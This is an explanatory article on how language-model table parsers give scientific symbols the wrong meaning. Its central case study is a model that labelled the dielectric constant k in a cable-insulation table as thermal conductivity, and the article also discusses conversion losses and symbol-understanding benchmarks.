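# How language models misread symbols in scientific tables, and why their wrong explanations sound confident

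## What does a scientific table leave unsaid, and how does a language model read it?

A scientific table arranges measurements in rows and columns, usually with one material or sample per row and one quantity per column. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to turn such tables into sentences or database entries. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (Sundaram, Prusty and Batra, 2026) estimates that the materials science literature contains around ten million publications. It describes one project that used a language model and a smaller helper model to extract more than a million records on polymers from 2.4 million full articles, far too many records to check by hand.

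A table parser is software that copies numbers from a table and records what quantity each one represents. Parsers sometimes make copying mistakes. They also sometimes copy a number perfectly but attach the wrong quantity to it. This second error is a symbol misreading, in which the parser gives a symbol, abbreviation or unit a meaning that its author did not intend. It can happen because even an entirely correct table can contain very little information about what its columns mean.

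### What a correct table can omit

Scientific conventions favour short headers. NIST's *SP 330*, the American edition of the rules for the International System of Units, treats a value as a number multiplied by a unit, so p = 48 kPa can also be written as p/kPa = 48. Authors use p/kPa as a column header and put only numbers underneath. In NIST's example, the column contains 48.73, 72.87 and 135.42. Anyone who knows that kilopascals measure pressure can work out what p is, but the word "pressure" appears nowhere.

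Readers often can't identify a quantity from its unit, and NIST's rule is that a unit should never be the sole source of information about a quantity. For example, *Toward Reliable Ad-hoc Scientific Information Extraction* (2024) reproduces part of a table of alloy measurements with three columns headed σ0.2, σp and σΓ. All three are stresses in megapascals, and their values for the as-rolled alloy are similar, at 1438, 1495 and 1218. The reader needs the caption to learn which one is the yield strength, the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently.

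Some quantities have no unit at all. Refractive index, for instance, is a pure number, and under NIST's rules an author writes n = 1.51 and stops. A number with nothing after it may therefore be a pure number, or it may be a number whose unit the author forgot, and the two look identical on the page. Good instructions to the model do not fully remove the ambiguity. A prompt in *Ontology-aligned structuring and reuse of multimodal materials data and workflows* (2026) forbids the model to invent units and tells it to enter "null" where the unit is truly absent. That is sensible, but a pure number and a forgotten unit can then end up with the same blank. (The prompt also has to deal with small superscript letters, which in many tables mark values that the authors took from someone else's work.)

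Sundaram and colleagues note that table headers may be merged, transposed or abbreviated, and that the meaning of a symbol may be given only in the caption or the surrounding text. An author may define an abbreviation in the introduction and not use it in a table until many pages later. Ordinary words can also be ambiguous, because "strength" might mean yield, ultimate or compressive strength.

None of this breaks the rules. Symbols for units are mandatory, but symbols for quantities are only recommended, as *Physical Quantities and Units*, from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, also states. Authors may choose their own quantity symbols as long as they define them clearly, though not necessarily in the table.

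Sometimes the data in a table are missing or wrong. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) reports that 34% of the papers it drew on did not give the proportions of the concrete mix in tables, and more than 60% did not give its compressive strength there. It also found incorrect or inconsistent units in the published papers, and values that authors had assigned to the wrong material. A parser will reproduce such errors even if it copies the table correctly.

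### Three quantities, and too few letters

In *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Sobhan and Haque (2025) built a parser whose language model mistook k, the relative permittivity of cable insulation, for thermal conductivity. The table's three columns were headed "Type of Insulation", "k" and "tan δ". In the row for PVC, the plastic around many household wires, k was 5.8 and tan δ was 8.0 × 10⁻³.

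**Relative permittivity** compares a material with empty space. Two metal plates with a vacuum between them store a certain amount of electric charge at a given voltage. With PVC filling the gap they store more, and relative permittivity is how many times more: 5.8 times, going by the table. Electropedia's *relative permittivity* (2021), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the absolute permittivity ε divided by the electric constant ε₀, which belongs to the vacuum:

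εr = ε / ε₀, with ε₀ ≈ 8.854 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre.

For the PVC in the table ε comes to about 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹ farads per metre. The ratio itself has no unit.

Engineers write this ratio as εr, κ, k or Dk. The *Glossary* from Keysight, a maker of electronic test instruments, adds that some people drop the subscript and write ε, which is properly the symbol for absolute permittivity. The ratio is also still commonly called the "dielectric constant", although Electropedia marks that term as deprecated. Electropedia's *absolute permittivity* (2021) lists the same term as a deprecated name for absolute permittivity too. The term has therefore been used both for a pure number near 6 and for a quantity in farads per metre whose numerical value is about a hundred billion times smaller.

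**Loss tangent**, or tan δ, describes how much energy an insulator wastes. In an alternating electric field the material stores energy and gives most of it back, and some of it turns into heat. Keysight's wording is the ratio of energy lost to energy stored per cycle. To do the calculation, engineers split the relative permittivity into a part for storage, ε′, and a part for loss, ε″, and Electropedia's *dielectric dissipation factor* (2010) gives the ratio of the two:

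tan δ = ε″ / ε′

If ε′ and ε″ are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, δ is the angle next to ε′, so tan δ is ε″ divided by ε′. With ε′ = 5.8 and tan δ = 0.008, the loss part ε″ is about 0.046. Tan δ is also a pure number; PTB's *LossTangent* (2025), from Germany's national metrology institute, gives its unit as 1. It is also called the dissipation factor, D or DDF.

Good insulators have small loss tangents. Because a pure number cannot take a prefix such as "milli", authors write these values with powers of ten, and they often move the power into the column header to save space. Under NIST's algebra, a loss tangent of 0.008 can appear as 8.0 in a column headed "10³ tan δ". Other authors write "tan δ (×10⁻³)" above the same 8.0 and expect the reader to multiply the cell by 10⁻³. Read as algebra, that header would make the loss tangent 8,000. The two readings differ by a factor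 of a million, and the cell doesn't show which is right.

**Thermal conductivity**, λ, measures how readily heat flows through a material, in watts per metre-kelvin, W/(m·K), and is unrelated to electric charge. Electropedia's *thermal conductivity* (2011) defines it by φ = −λ grad T, where φ is the heat flowing through each square metre per second and grad T is how steeply the temperature changes with distance. The minus sign is there because heat flows from hot to cold. A slab one metre thick, with one side a degree warmer than the other, passes λ watts through each square metre. IEEE's *Thermal conductivity* gives about 400 for copper, about 1 for glass and less than 0.02 for aerogel, a very light insulating foam.

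Electropedia uses λ for thermal conductivity. Many engineers write k, and researchers who study thermoelectric materials usually write κ. Keysight uses κ for relative permittivity, so replacing k with κ does not remove the ambiguity.

The shortage of letters runs through the whole of physics and chemistry. These are some of the symbols most likely to cause trouble in a table:

| Symbol | Possible meaning | Usual unit |
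|---|---|---|
| k | thermal conductivity | W/(m·K) |
| | relative permittivity | none |
| | Boltzmann constant, which links temperature to energy | J/K |
| | wavenumber, a measure of how closely spaced waves are | 1/m |
| ε | permittivity | F/m, or none if relative |
| | strain, the stretch of a material relative to its length | none, or % |
| | emissivity, how well a surface radiates heat | none |
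| σ | stress | Pa |
| | electrical conductivity | S/m |
| | standard deviation | the unit of the data |
| μ | magnetic permeability | H/m |
| | viscosity | Pa·s |
| | the prefix "micro", as in μm | multiplies a unit by 10⁻⁶ |

IUPAC's *Quantities, Units and Symbols in Physical Chemistry* (2023) lists only some of the meanings a symbol can have. Its index gives nine for an italic k without a subscript and a dozen for σ. The nine include thermal conductivity but not relative permittivity, and the index also omits emissivity under ε and standard deviation under σ, so it leaves out some of the most common uses in engineering and statistics. Typography helps a little, because symbols for quantities are italic and those for units and their prefixes are upright. In careful printing, this distinguishes the italic μ for viscosity from the upright μ for "micro".

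### From the page to an answer

If a manual is a scan, Sobhan and Haque's parser first uses optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the pictures of letters into text. It then makes an image of each page and runs YOLO, a neural network for detecting objects in pictures, to find the tables. A software library called Unstructured rebuilds the rows and columns and writes each table out as HTML, the markup language of web pages. Turning a two-dimensional table into a line of text is called serialisation. The most common format is Markdown, a simpler notation than HTML, according to *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), a survey of such systems. In Markdown the PVC row would be `| PVC | 5.8 | 8.0 × 10⁻³ |`.

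Newer systems merge several of these stages. According to *Semantic Triplet Restoration* (2026), older software such as PaddleX detects the table, straightens it, recognises the cells and restores the HTML in separate steps, while the models that have been replacing it since 2023 turn a picture of a table into HTML or Markdown in one step. Either way, the table usually becomes text. The tools in *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) also turned tables into text before extracting anything, and only two of them, LangChain and Kimi, could get data out of tables.

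A language model then describes the table or extracts entries from it. Sobhan and Haque wanted a description, so they prompted the model to explain every row thoroughly and include every number. Prompts for building a database more often contain a form with slots for the material, property, value and unit. If a slot is labelled "material property" rather than "hardness", the model has to name the property itself. Sundaram and colleagues consider forms with such general labels useful for building large databases but less accurate.

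The results may go straight into a database. Sobhan and Haque instead put theirs into a document store for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions using passages that software retrieves. Their software splits the documents into chunks of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects have vectors that are close together. The software also converts the user's question into a vector and picks the ten chunks with the nearest vectors. A language model ranks those chunks and keeps the best three, and the model writes its answer from them.

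The store contains both the original manual and the model's description of the tables. Sobhan and Haque explain that the ranking step picks the description because the information is clearer there. Someone who asks about a table therefore gets an answer based on what the model wrote about it earlier.

### Wrong number or wrong meaning

The three cells in the PVC row are "PVC", "5.8" and "8.0 × 10⁻³". Suppose a parser turns them into "PVC has a relative permittivity of 8.5 and a loss tangent of 8.0 × 10⁻³". This is a value error, because both quantities are named correctly but the digits of 5.8 are swapped. Omitting a number, assigning the 5.8 to another plastic, or dropping the 10⁻³ from the loss tangent would also be a value error.

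Now suppose the sentence is "PVC has a thermal conductivity of 5.8 and a loss tangent of 8.0 × 10⁻³". This is a symbol misreading, but a cell-by-cell comparison with the table would not catch it, because the material name and both numbers match.

Published error counts do not always distinguish value errors from misread headers. *Toward Reliable Ad-hoc Scientific Information Extraction* reports that the model extracted three of the eight yield strengths in the alloy table, even though the caption identified the right column. The count would be the same if the model had skipped five cells, which would be a value error, or if it had taken five numbers from a neighbouring σ column, which would be a misreading of the header.

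A misread header affects every value beneath it, whereas a wrong digit usually affects only one cell. Sobhan and Haque's table lists six kinds of insulation, so giving k the wrong meaning produces six wrong statements, each with the correct number.

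## What went wrong when a model explained a table of cable insulation?

Sobhan and Haque, of the electrical engineering department at the Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology, posted their paper on 29 June 2025. They wanted a system that could answer questions about technical manuals, including scanned ones, using only models that anyone can download. They printed the table of cable insulation and the model's explanation of it as an example of their table parser at work, and did not notice that the explanation was wrong.

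These are the six rows, with the abbreviations spelled out:

| Type of insulation | What it is | k | tan δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impregnated paper | paper soaked in oil or a similar compound | 3.5 | 2.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Impregnated PPP | a laminate of paper and polypropylene, also soaked | 2.7 | 0.7 × 10⁻³ |
| PVC | polyvinyl chloride | 5.8 | 8.0 × 10⁻³ |
| XLPE | cross-linked polyethylene | 2.3 | 0.1 × 10⁻³ |
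| HDPE | high-density polyethylene | 2.3 | 0.1 × 10⁻³ |
| EPR | ethylene propylene rubber | 2.8 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ |

### The prompt

Sobhan and Haque added a description step because a table's borders disappear when its text becomes vectors. In their example, a small timetable has the heading "Activity" spanning two narrower columns, "Morning" and "Night". Without the borders, a model may be unable to tell which entry belongs to "Night", or even which words are headings. Writing a sentence for each row, such as one saying that person A has class in the morning and studies at night, avoids the problem.

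Their program therefore put each table's HTML into a prompt and sent it to Gemma-2-9b-it, a model Google released in 2024. The model has about nine billion parameters, the numbers set during training, which made it small even then. The "it" stands for "instruction-tuned", meaning that Google trained the model further to do what a prompt asks. Sobhan and Haque ran it through Groq, a company that hosts open models, and preferred it to the other models there because it followed the prompt most strictly.

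The prompt requires every row and every number, and it includes one example. If the headings are "Person" and "Hobby" and a row contains "A" and "Sleep", the model should write that person A's hobby is to sleep. The example shows how to join a heading to a cell, but both headings are ordinary words, so it doesn't help with a heading that is a single letter. The prompt doesn't mention symbols and has no instruction to point out unclear headings. The table's HTML is the only part of the document it includes.

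### Twelve correct numbers and one wrong quantity

The output covers all six materials row by row, and all twelve numbers match the extracted table. The only difference is that it writes 8.0 × 10⁻³ as 8 × 10⁻³, which is the same value.

The model wrote that 3.5 "represents the thermal conductivity (k) of impregnated paper." It correctly defined thermal conductivity as a measure of how easily heat passes through a material, with a higher k meaning that heat passes more easily. For the other five rows, it repeated the label without the definition, calling 5.8 the thermal conductivity of PVC and 2.3 that of XLPE. None of the six statements includes a "probably" or a "may", or gives a unit, although a thermal conductivity needs one.

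The model correctly described the other column, tan δ, as the tangent of the dissipation angle (engineers more often say "loss angle"), "a measure of dielectric loss in the material". In the first row it wrote that tan δ "likely refers to" this quantity, and in the remaining rows it dropped the "likely". The output therefore links tan δ to the electrical behaviour of an insulator and the column beside it to heat.

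The model used "likely" again when it expanded PPP as "likely Polypropylene", which is only half right. *Development of 500 kV AC Cable Employing Laminar Insulation* (Bahder, Eager and colleagues, 1978) reports tests of PPP and other materials for very-high-voltage cables, and describes PPP as a film of polypropylene between two layers of cellulose paper. A 1979 report from the US National Bureau of Standards also describes it as a paper-polypropylene-paper laminate. The model expanded the other four abbreviations correctly and without hedging.

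A reader who used the word "likely" to decide what to check would have looked up tan δ, which the model had explained correctly, and PPP, which it had explained partly correctly, but would have found no reason in the wording to check k.

### The manual defines k

Sobhan and Haque don't name the table's source, but one of the three manuals they used to train their system is called *Power Cable Testing*. Lackovic's (2018) course text of that title contains what is almost certainly the same table. It lists the same six materials in the same order under the same three headings, and eleven of the twelve numbers agree. Another of the three manuals provides a second link to Lackovic. Some reference answers in Sobhan and Haque's test set match sentences in Lackovic's *Power Transformer Testing* (2018) word for word, including the slightly odd phrase "to assess transformer windings condition".

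The twelfth number is the loss tangent of PVC, which is 0.7 × 10⁻³ in Lackovic and 8.0 × 10⁻³ in Sobhan and Haque. Character recognition is unlikely to have turned one into the other. The manual may exist in more than one version, or someone may have corrected it. Lackovic's value looks like a mistake, because it repeats the cell directly above it and is very low for PVC. myElectrical's *Cable Insulation Properties*, a reference page for engineers, gives 0.04 to 0.1, so even 8.0 × 10⁻³ is somewhat low.

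The manual defines k clearly. Just before the table, Lackovic gives a formula for the capacitance of a cable and states underneath that "k is the insulation dielectric constant", using the older name for relative permittivity. The table itself is titled "Typical values of dielectric constant k and tan δ". Seven pages later, in the instructions for calibrating an instrument that detects small electrical discharges, k is a constant that the tester adjusts until the reading is correct. The letter therefore has two meanings in a 25-page stretch of the manual, and neither is thermal conductivity.

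The extracted table that Sobhan and Haque print has no title. If the HTML had no title either, the model's input contained the letter k without the words that explain it.

This table also needed little help with its layout, since it has one row of headings, no merged cells and three short columns. In the text layer of Lackovic's PDF, the title comes immediately before the data, and each material is followed by its two numbers in the right order. A plain copy of that page would have kept "dielectric constant k" next to the values. The description step, meant to help with layout, replaced a heading explained in the manual with one that contradicts it.

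The document store holds both versions, so a search could return Lackovic's definition as well as the model's. But the ranking step ranks clearer text higher, and "the thermal conductivity of Polyvinyl Chloride (PVC)" is clearer than k alone.

### The values do not fit thermal conductivity

The numbers themselves rule out the model's reading, even without the manual.

myElectrical gives ordinary PVC a relative permittivity of between 3.6 and 6 at 50 Hz, the frequency of the electricity supply in most of the world. The table's 5.8 is inside that range. A comparison of plastics from myCableEngineering has both properties for HDPE: its relative permittivity is 2.3, exactly the k in the table, and its thermal conductivity is 0.4 W/(m·K).

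*Thermal and Mechanical Properties of EPR and XLPE Cable Compounds* (Qi and Boggs, 2006) is a better source on heat. Qi and Boggs measured four commercial kinds of EPR and one of XLPE between 20 and 140 °C. They placed a thin, straight heat source inside the material and ran it at constant power. After about a minute, the source's temperature rises linearly with the logarithm of time, and the slope gives the thermal conductivity. A steeper slope means the material conducts heat away more slowly. They put the precision at better than 3%.

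They list thermal conductivities of 0.1 to 0.3 W/(m·K) for polymers and 1 to 2 for good soil. The smallest k in the cable table is 2.3, more than seven times the highest polymer value. If 5.8 were the thermal conductivity of PVC, a PVC cable sheath would conduct heat several times better than the soil around it.

The model's mistake is partly understandable, because Qi and Boggs use k for thermal conductivity in an article about two of the six materials in the table. Someone who knew only that the subject was cable insulation and the symbol was k could reasonably have considered either meaning, but the values in the table show which one is correct.

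Cable engineers usually work with thermal resistivity, which is 1 divided by thermal conductivity and describes how strongly a material resists the flow of heat. IEC 60287, the international standard for calculating how much current a cable can carry, gives a value for each type of insulation. XLPE has a thermal resistivity of 3.5 K·m/W, so its thermal conductivity is 1/3.5, or about 0.29 W/(m·K). The same calculation for all six materials gives:

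| Insulation | k in the table | Thermal resistivity, K·m/W | Thermal conductivity, W/(m·K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impregnated paper | 3.5 | 5.0 to 6.0 | 0.17 to 0.20 |
| PPP | 2.7 | 5.5 | 0.18 |
| PVC | 5.8 | 5.0 to 6.0 | 0.17 to 0.20 |
| XLPE | 2.3 | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| HDPE | 2.3 | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| EPR | 2.8 | 3.5 to 5.0 | 0.20 to 0.29 |

(The ranges are there because the standard distinguishes between low-voltage and higher-voltage cables for PVC and EPR, and between several constructions for paper.)

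The misreading makes all six values too high, by a factor of about 8 for XLPE and between 29 and 35 for PVC. Because the factor varies, the misreading also changes the ranking of the materials. PVC is among the worst heat conductors of the six, and XLPE conducts heat about one and a half times as well. In the model's explanation, PVC is the best of the six and conducts heat two and a half times as well as XLPE.

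A quick check could miss this error because the k values, which run from 2.3 to 5.8, overlap with the thermal resistivities in the standard, which run from 3.5 to 6.0. Someone who half-remembers that the "thermal" figure for PVC is between 5 and 6 will accept 5.8. Qi and Boggs list polymers at 300 to 1,000 °C·cm/W, which is 3 to 10 K·m/W, so impregnated paper at 3.5 would pass as well. The overlap is a coincidence, since the two quantities are unrelated and have different units. Even if k were thermal resistivity, the model's explanation would be wrong, because it said that a material with a high k conducts heat well, when a high thermal resistivity means that it conducts heat badly.

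Engineers do need the real figure. The heat that a buried cable produces has to pass through its insulation and into the soil, and Qi and Boggs explain that this limits how much power the cable can transmit. The temperature difference across the insulation is

ΔT = q × ρ × ln(dᵢ/d꜀) / 2π

where q is the heat leaving each metre of cable, ρ is the thermal resistivity, and dᵢ and d꜀ are the diameters of the insulation and the conductor. Suppose that the insulation is PVC, that its diameter is twice that of the conductor, and that each metre gives off 20 watts. With the standard's value of 6.0 for ρ, the conductor is about 13 °C hotter than the outside of the insulation. With a thermal conductivity of 5.8, the difference comes out at 0.4 °C. An engineer who trusted the second figure would think that the insulation was hardly holding in any heat, and might let the cable carry too much current.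 (Sobhan and Haque don't report anyone using the output in this way.)

### What the two columns are for

The table comes from the section on testing old cables in Lackovic's manual. Dielectric loss is the energy that insulation turns into heat under an alternating voltage. As insulation ages, water can seep into it in branching patterns called water trees, which increase the loss. Testers therefore measure this loss as tan δ and compare it with the value expected for healthy insulation. The table gives a typical value of 0.1 × 10⁻³ for XLPE, and Lackovic cites a threshold of 2.2 × 10⁻³, above which water trees have probably damaged the insulation. The measuring equipment has to resolve differences of 0.1 × 10⁻³, which is as small as the typical XLPE value.

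The tan δ column can be used alone for that test. To find out how much heat a cable produces, an engineer needs k too. Lackovic gives two formulas, one for the capacitance C of each metre of cable and one for its conductance G, which determines the loss:

C = 2π k ε₀ / ln(dᵢ/d꜀)

G = 2π f C tan δ

Here f is the frequency and ε₀ is the electric constant. Multiplying G by the square of the voltage V gives the heat produced in each metre:

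P = 4π² f ε₀ V² × k tan δ / ln(dᵢ/d꜀)

Between two cables with the same dimensions, voltage and frequency, everything cancels except k × tan δ. The first factor determines how much charge moves in each cycle, and the second how much of the energy is lost. For the values that Sobhan and Haque printed, the products are:

| Insulation | k × tan δ | Loss compared with XLPE |
|---|---|---|
| Impregnated paper | 8.05 × 10⁻³ | 35 times |
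| PPP | 1.89 × 10⁻³ | 8 times |
| PVC | 46.4 × 10⁻³ | 202 times |
| XLPE | 0.23 × 10⁻³ | the same |
| HDPE | 0.23 × 10⁻³ | the same |
| EPR | 9.80 × 10⁻³ | 43 times |

The figure for PVC depends on the disputed cell. With the 0.7 × 10⁻³ in Lackovic's version, it falls from 202 to about 18.

In a 50 Hz cable with 38,000 volts between its conductor and earth, and insulation twice as wide as the conductor, impregnated paper would turn about 290 watts into heat in every kilometre, and XLPE about 8 watts. According to myElectrical's *Dielectric loss in cables*, engineers following IEC 60287 should include dielectric loss for solid impregnated paper above this same voltage, 38 kV. The limit is only 6 kV for PVC, but 127 kV for unfilled XLPE, which is the order we would expect from the products. EPR, which seems to be misprinted on the page as "EDR", fits less well because its limit of 63.5 kV is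 higher than that of solid paper, although its product is slightly larger.

Measurements on finished cables also support reading k as relative permittivity. Bahder and colleagues found that their PPP cables had 25% less capacitance than conventional paper cables and one-fifth of the dielectric loss. Capacitance is proportional to relative permittivity, and the table's k is 23% lower for PPP than for paper. The table's k × tan δ for PPP is a little under a quarter of the value for paper, near the measured one-fifth for loss. The match is not exact, and the cables may have differed in other ways, but it is close for values from different sources decades apart. If k were thermal conductivity, there would be no reason to expect it to follow capacitance.

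At least one national standard requires testers to calculate almost the same product for PVC. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS 10810 (Part 48)* (1984), testers heat a sample of cable, switch off the heating, and immediately measure its capacitance and power factor at 2 kV. For PVC cables, they then calculate the relative permittivity from the capacitance and multiply it by the power factor. In a good insulator, the power factor is practically equal to tan δ.

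A reader who believes that k is about heat can't do any of this. They can still compare the tan δ values, but these understate the differences. By tan δ alone, paper loses 23 times as much energy as XLPE and PVC loses 80 times as much, when the real factors are 35 and 202. In the table as printed, PVC produces by far the most heat, and by the standard's figures it is also one of the worst at letting heat out. But the model's explanation would also lead a reader to think that PVC gets rid of its heat better than any of the others.

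### One table and one small model

Sobhan and Haque judged that their system's summaries of tables were "always to the point and precise", although in the same passage they complained that the model they used for pictures sometimes added unnecessary description in place of specific details. Their verdict on the tables is understandable if they were checking for wrong values, because there are none. But the two are electrical engineers publishing in their own field, and they evidently either did not ask what k meant or did not notice the mistake.

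They chose this table to illustrate success, so it is unlikely to have been picked as an especially bad case. That makes the error a little more worrying than if a critic had searched hundreds of outputs for it. But it is only one example, and if it were a random sample of the parser's work, one failure in one attempt would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. The six wrong statements count as one failure because the model gave the symbol a wrong meaning in the first row and repeated it in the next five.

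The example also comes from a nine-billion-parameter model that was already a year old when the paper appeared. Much stronger models have come out since, and the example doesn't show how often they would make the same mistake. The paper doesn't show whether the error ever reached a user. The system scored well on a test of 50 questions, but none of the questions that Sobhan and Haque printed is about cable insulation.

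They also did not rerun the prompt with the table's title included, which would have been easy. If the words "dielectric constant k" had corrected all six rows, the main fault would lie with the software that separated the table from its title. If the model had still written "thermal conductivity", the fault would lie in how it weighed the document against what it had learned in training.

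## Why does a model give a symbol the wrong meaning?

The manual that Sobhan and Haque used defines k, but their software probably cut the definition before the language model started writing. Losing a definition during conversion is one cause of misread symbols. A model can also write the same wrong sentence when the definition is in its input, by giving the symbol the meaning it usually has elsewhere.

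### What never reaches the model

Software that turns a page into text can change a symbol before any language model reads it. Character recognition can turn ε into e, or μ into u, because they look alike. Errors can also occur in a PDF with no scanned pages if it uses Symbol, one of the fourteen standard PDF fonts, which stores Greek letters under Latin ones, such as κ under k, ε under e, δ under d and μ under m. A program that copies the stored letters and ignores the font will turn κ into k, tan δ into tan d, and a coating thickness of 5 μm into 5 mm, which is a thousand times too large.

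Some of these changes are harmless. Engineers often type "um" for μm, and a model will probably read it correctly. But e already has two familiar meanings, the charge of a proton and the number 2.718, and neither is related to permittivity.

Exponents are small and raised, so they are easy to lose. The loss tangent of PVC in the cable table is 8.0 × 10⁻³. If the software keeps the characters but not the raised position, the cell becomes 8.0 × 10-3, which equals 77. If the minus sign disappears too, it becomes 8.0 × 103, or 824. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a test on physical constants, an audit found that the first version of the value-extraction software had dropped exponents. Without its exponent, the proton's charge of 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs becomes 1.602 coulombs, although every remaining digit is correct. Losing an exponent changes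 the value, but it can also lead a model to misread the symbol, because the size of the numbers is a clue to what a column measures.

A model can also misread a symbol when a table has two levels of headings. In a table of plastics, for example, "Thermal" might stand above one column labelled k and "Electrical" above another. A reader can tell the columns apart by their upper headings. HTML can record that a heading covers several columns, but an ordinary Markdown table cannot, so the converter has to repeat the upper heading, merge it with the lower one or drop it. If it drops the upper row, the model receives two columns called k and can tell them apart only by their numbers.

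Tables often put units in a separate row below the headings. A converter may treat that row as data, or discard it because it contains no numbers. A column of thermal conductivities labelled k then loses its unit, W/(m·K), and the model could mistake k for relative permittivity, the reverse of the mistake in the cable table.

A table's title, caption and footnotes lie outside the grid of cells, so software that finds tables by drawing a box around the grid will leave them out unless its developers have allowed for them. The symbol's definition may also be several pages away, in a part of the document that the model doesn't receive.

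### How much does the surrounding text help?

For *STEM-PoM*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 2,109 symbols from 453 scientific papers, and experts labelled each one as a variable, a constant, an operator or a "unit descriptor". Models had to pick the right label after reading one surrounding sentence, ten surrounding sentences or the whole paper.

GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, scored 64.9% when given one sentence of text, 67.4% with ten sentences and 68.5% with the whole paper. Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model, improved more, from 36.8% to 45.9%. Zou and colleagues suggest that weaker models depend more on the text because they have learned less in training. More text did not always help. Llama 3.1 70B scored 53.0% with ten sentences and 51.7% with the whole paper.

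These scores are less impressive than they look. Each one averages the results for the four labels equally, although 58.5% of the symbols are variables. If every symbol counts equally, GPT-4o's score with one sentence falls to about 62.5%, and a program that always answered "variable" would get 58.5%. Some of the dataset's labels are also debatable. A sample marks the f in "1/f noise" as a constant, though it stands for frequency, and the X in a displacement ΔX as a unit descriptor.

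The task was also easier than parsing a table, because a model that labels k a variable is marked correct whether it interprets k as permittivity or thermal conductivity. The experiment shows that extra text helped these 2024 models a little in identifying a symbol's type, but not how much a caption helps in identifying the quantity the symbol represents.

### Symbols in pictures

Some newer parsers give the model a picture of the page. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, March 2026) reports a test of nine models that accept images. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which have newer successors.

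The test has more than 13,000 questions about Chinese handwriting, emoji, mathematics, physics and chemistry. At the easiest level, the model must identify single symbols. At the next level it must combine several symbols, and at the hardest it must find mistakes or work out an unusual meaning. Five people also answered a sample of 1,000 questions.

Most models did badly on the easiest physics questions, which cover formulas, graphs and circuits. GPT-4o got 14.1% right, Qwen2.5-VL got 16.9%, and LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B, a small open model, got 1.8%. The best result Li and colleagues highlight is Gemini 2.5 Pro's 60.2% on electrical symbols.

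Models often did better on harder questions. In chemistry, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.7% on recognising the bonds in a molecule and 86.7% on predicting the product of a reaction. People, by contrast, became less accurate as the questions became harder. Li and colleagues conclude that the models make up for poor perception with what they have learned from text.

In the handwriting questions, some of the Chinese characters had missing or faulty strokes, which the models were supposed to report. Several models instead wrote down the nearest real character. A parser that did this with an unusual symbol would produce a clean table with a different symbol in it and no sign of the change.

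One physics example is closer to the cable table. In a circuit diagram, the letter P marked the sliding contact of a variable resistor. A model recognised the letter correctly but interpreted it as power, its usual meaning in electrical problems, and based its reasoning on that.

Overall, though, the low scores are weak evidence about tables, because so many of the questions involve drawings, while a printed k in a table cell is very easy to see. The models used printed letters wherever they could, identifying an ammeter by its A and a voltmeter by its V. One model read the formula y = log₂(x) off a graph when it was supposed to recognise the curve.

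### Choosing between meanings

Suppose the letter reaches the model intact. The model still has to settle on one of its meanings. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining earlier knowledge with new evidence, gives a simple way to think about this choice:

P(meaning | symbol, context) ∝ P(meaning) × P(context | meaning)

The left side is the probability of a meaning once we know the symbol and its surroundings. P(meaning) is the meaning's probability for this symbol before we look at the document. The meaning with the highest P(meaning) is the symbol's prior meaning. P(context | meaning) is how probable the surroundings would be if the meaning were correct. For example, a column of numbers beside tan δ is more probable if k is permittivity than if it is thermal conductivity. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we multiply the two terms for each meaning, then scale the results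 to add up to 100%.

Here is an invented example. Before reading the document, a model gives k a probability of 0.7 of being thermal conductivity and 0.1 of being relative permittivity. The other 0.2 belongs to meanings that the context rules out completely. The probability of the context is 0.02 if k is thermal conductivity and 0.5 if it is permittivity. Then:

thermal conductivity: 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014

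relative permittivity: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.050

Permittivity wins with 0.050 / 0.064, or 78%. Its prior was seven times lower, but the context fits it 25 times better.

Now suppose that the model gives the context too little weight. We can represent this by raising the second term to a power w:

P(meaning) × P(context | meaning)ʷ

The weight w ranges from 0, where the context has no effect, to 1, where it has its full effect. At w = 0.3, the 0.02 becomes 0.31 and the 0.5 becomes 0.81, so the context favours permittivity by a factor of only 2.6. That is too little to outweigh the prior, so thermal conductivity is still the more probable meaning, at 73%. The more probable meaning changes at w ≈ 0.60, where 25ʷ = 7.

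The same formula shows what happens if part of the context is missing. In the table below, the priors stay the same, but how strongly the context favours permittivity varies. These numbers are also invented.

| How strongly the context favours permittivity | Probability of thermal conductivity, w = 1 | The same, w = 0.3 | Thermal conductivity wins if w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 88% | 88% | anything |
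| 4 times | 64% | 82% | anything up to 1 |
| 25 times | 22% | 73% | below 0.60 |
| 1,000 times | 0.7% | 47% | below 0.28 |

A model will choose thermal conductivity if only a weak hint remains in the context, even if it gives that hint full weight. It will also do so if it has plenty of context but gives it too little weight. We can't tell from the output alone which has happened. But a title that spells out the meaning, as in the last row, will correct the answer unless the model almost ignores it.

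The formula describes how a language model behaves, not a measured mechanism. The model calculates the probability of the next token, and it need not have a separate step that multiplies a prior by another quantity.

One misreading can fill a whole column partly because a language model's output becomes part of its context as it writes. Once it has written "thermal conductivity (k)" for the first material, it is much more likely to give k the same meaning for the second.

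Researchers have measured something resembling w in a different kind of task. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) tested eight models that estimate physical quantities from video clips using a stated reference length. Multiplying the stated length by ten should also multiply an estimated length by ten, but in four of the models the typical answer grew only fivefold (10 to the power of 0.7).

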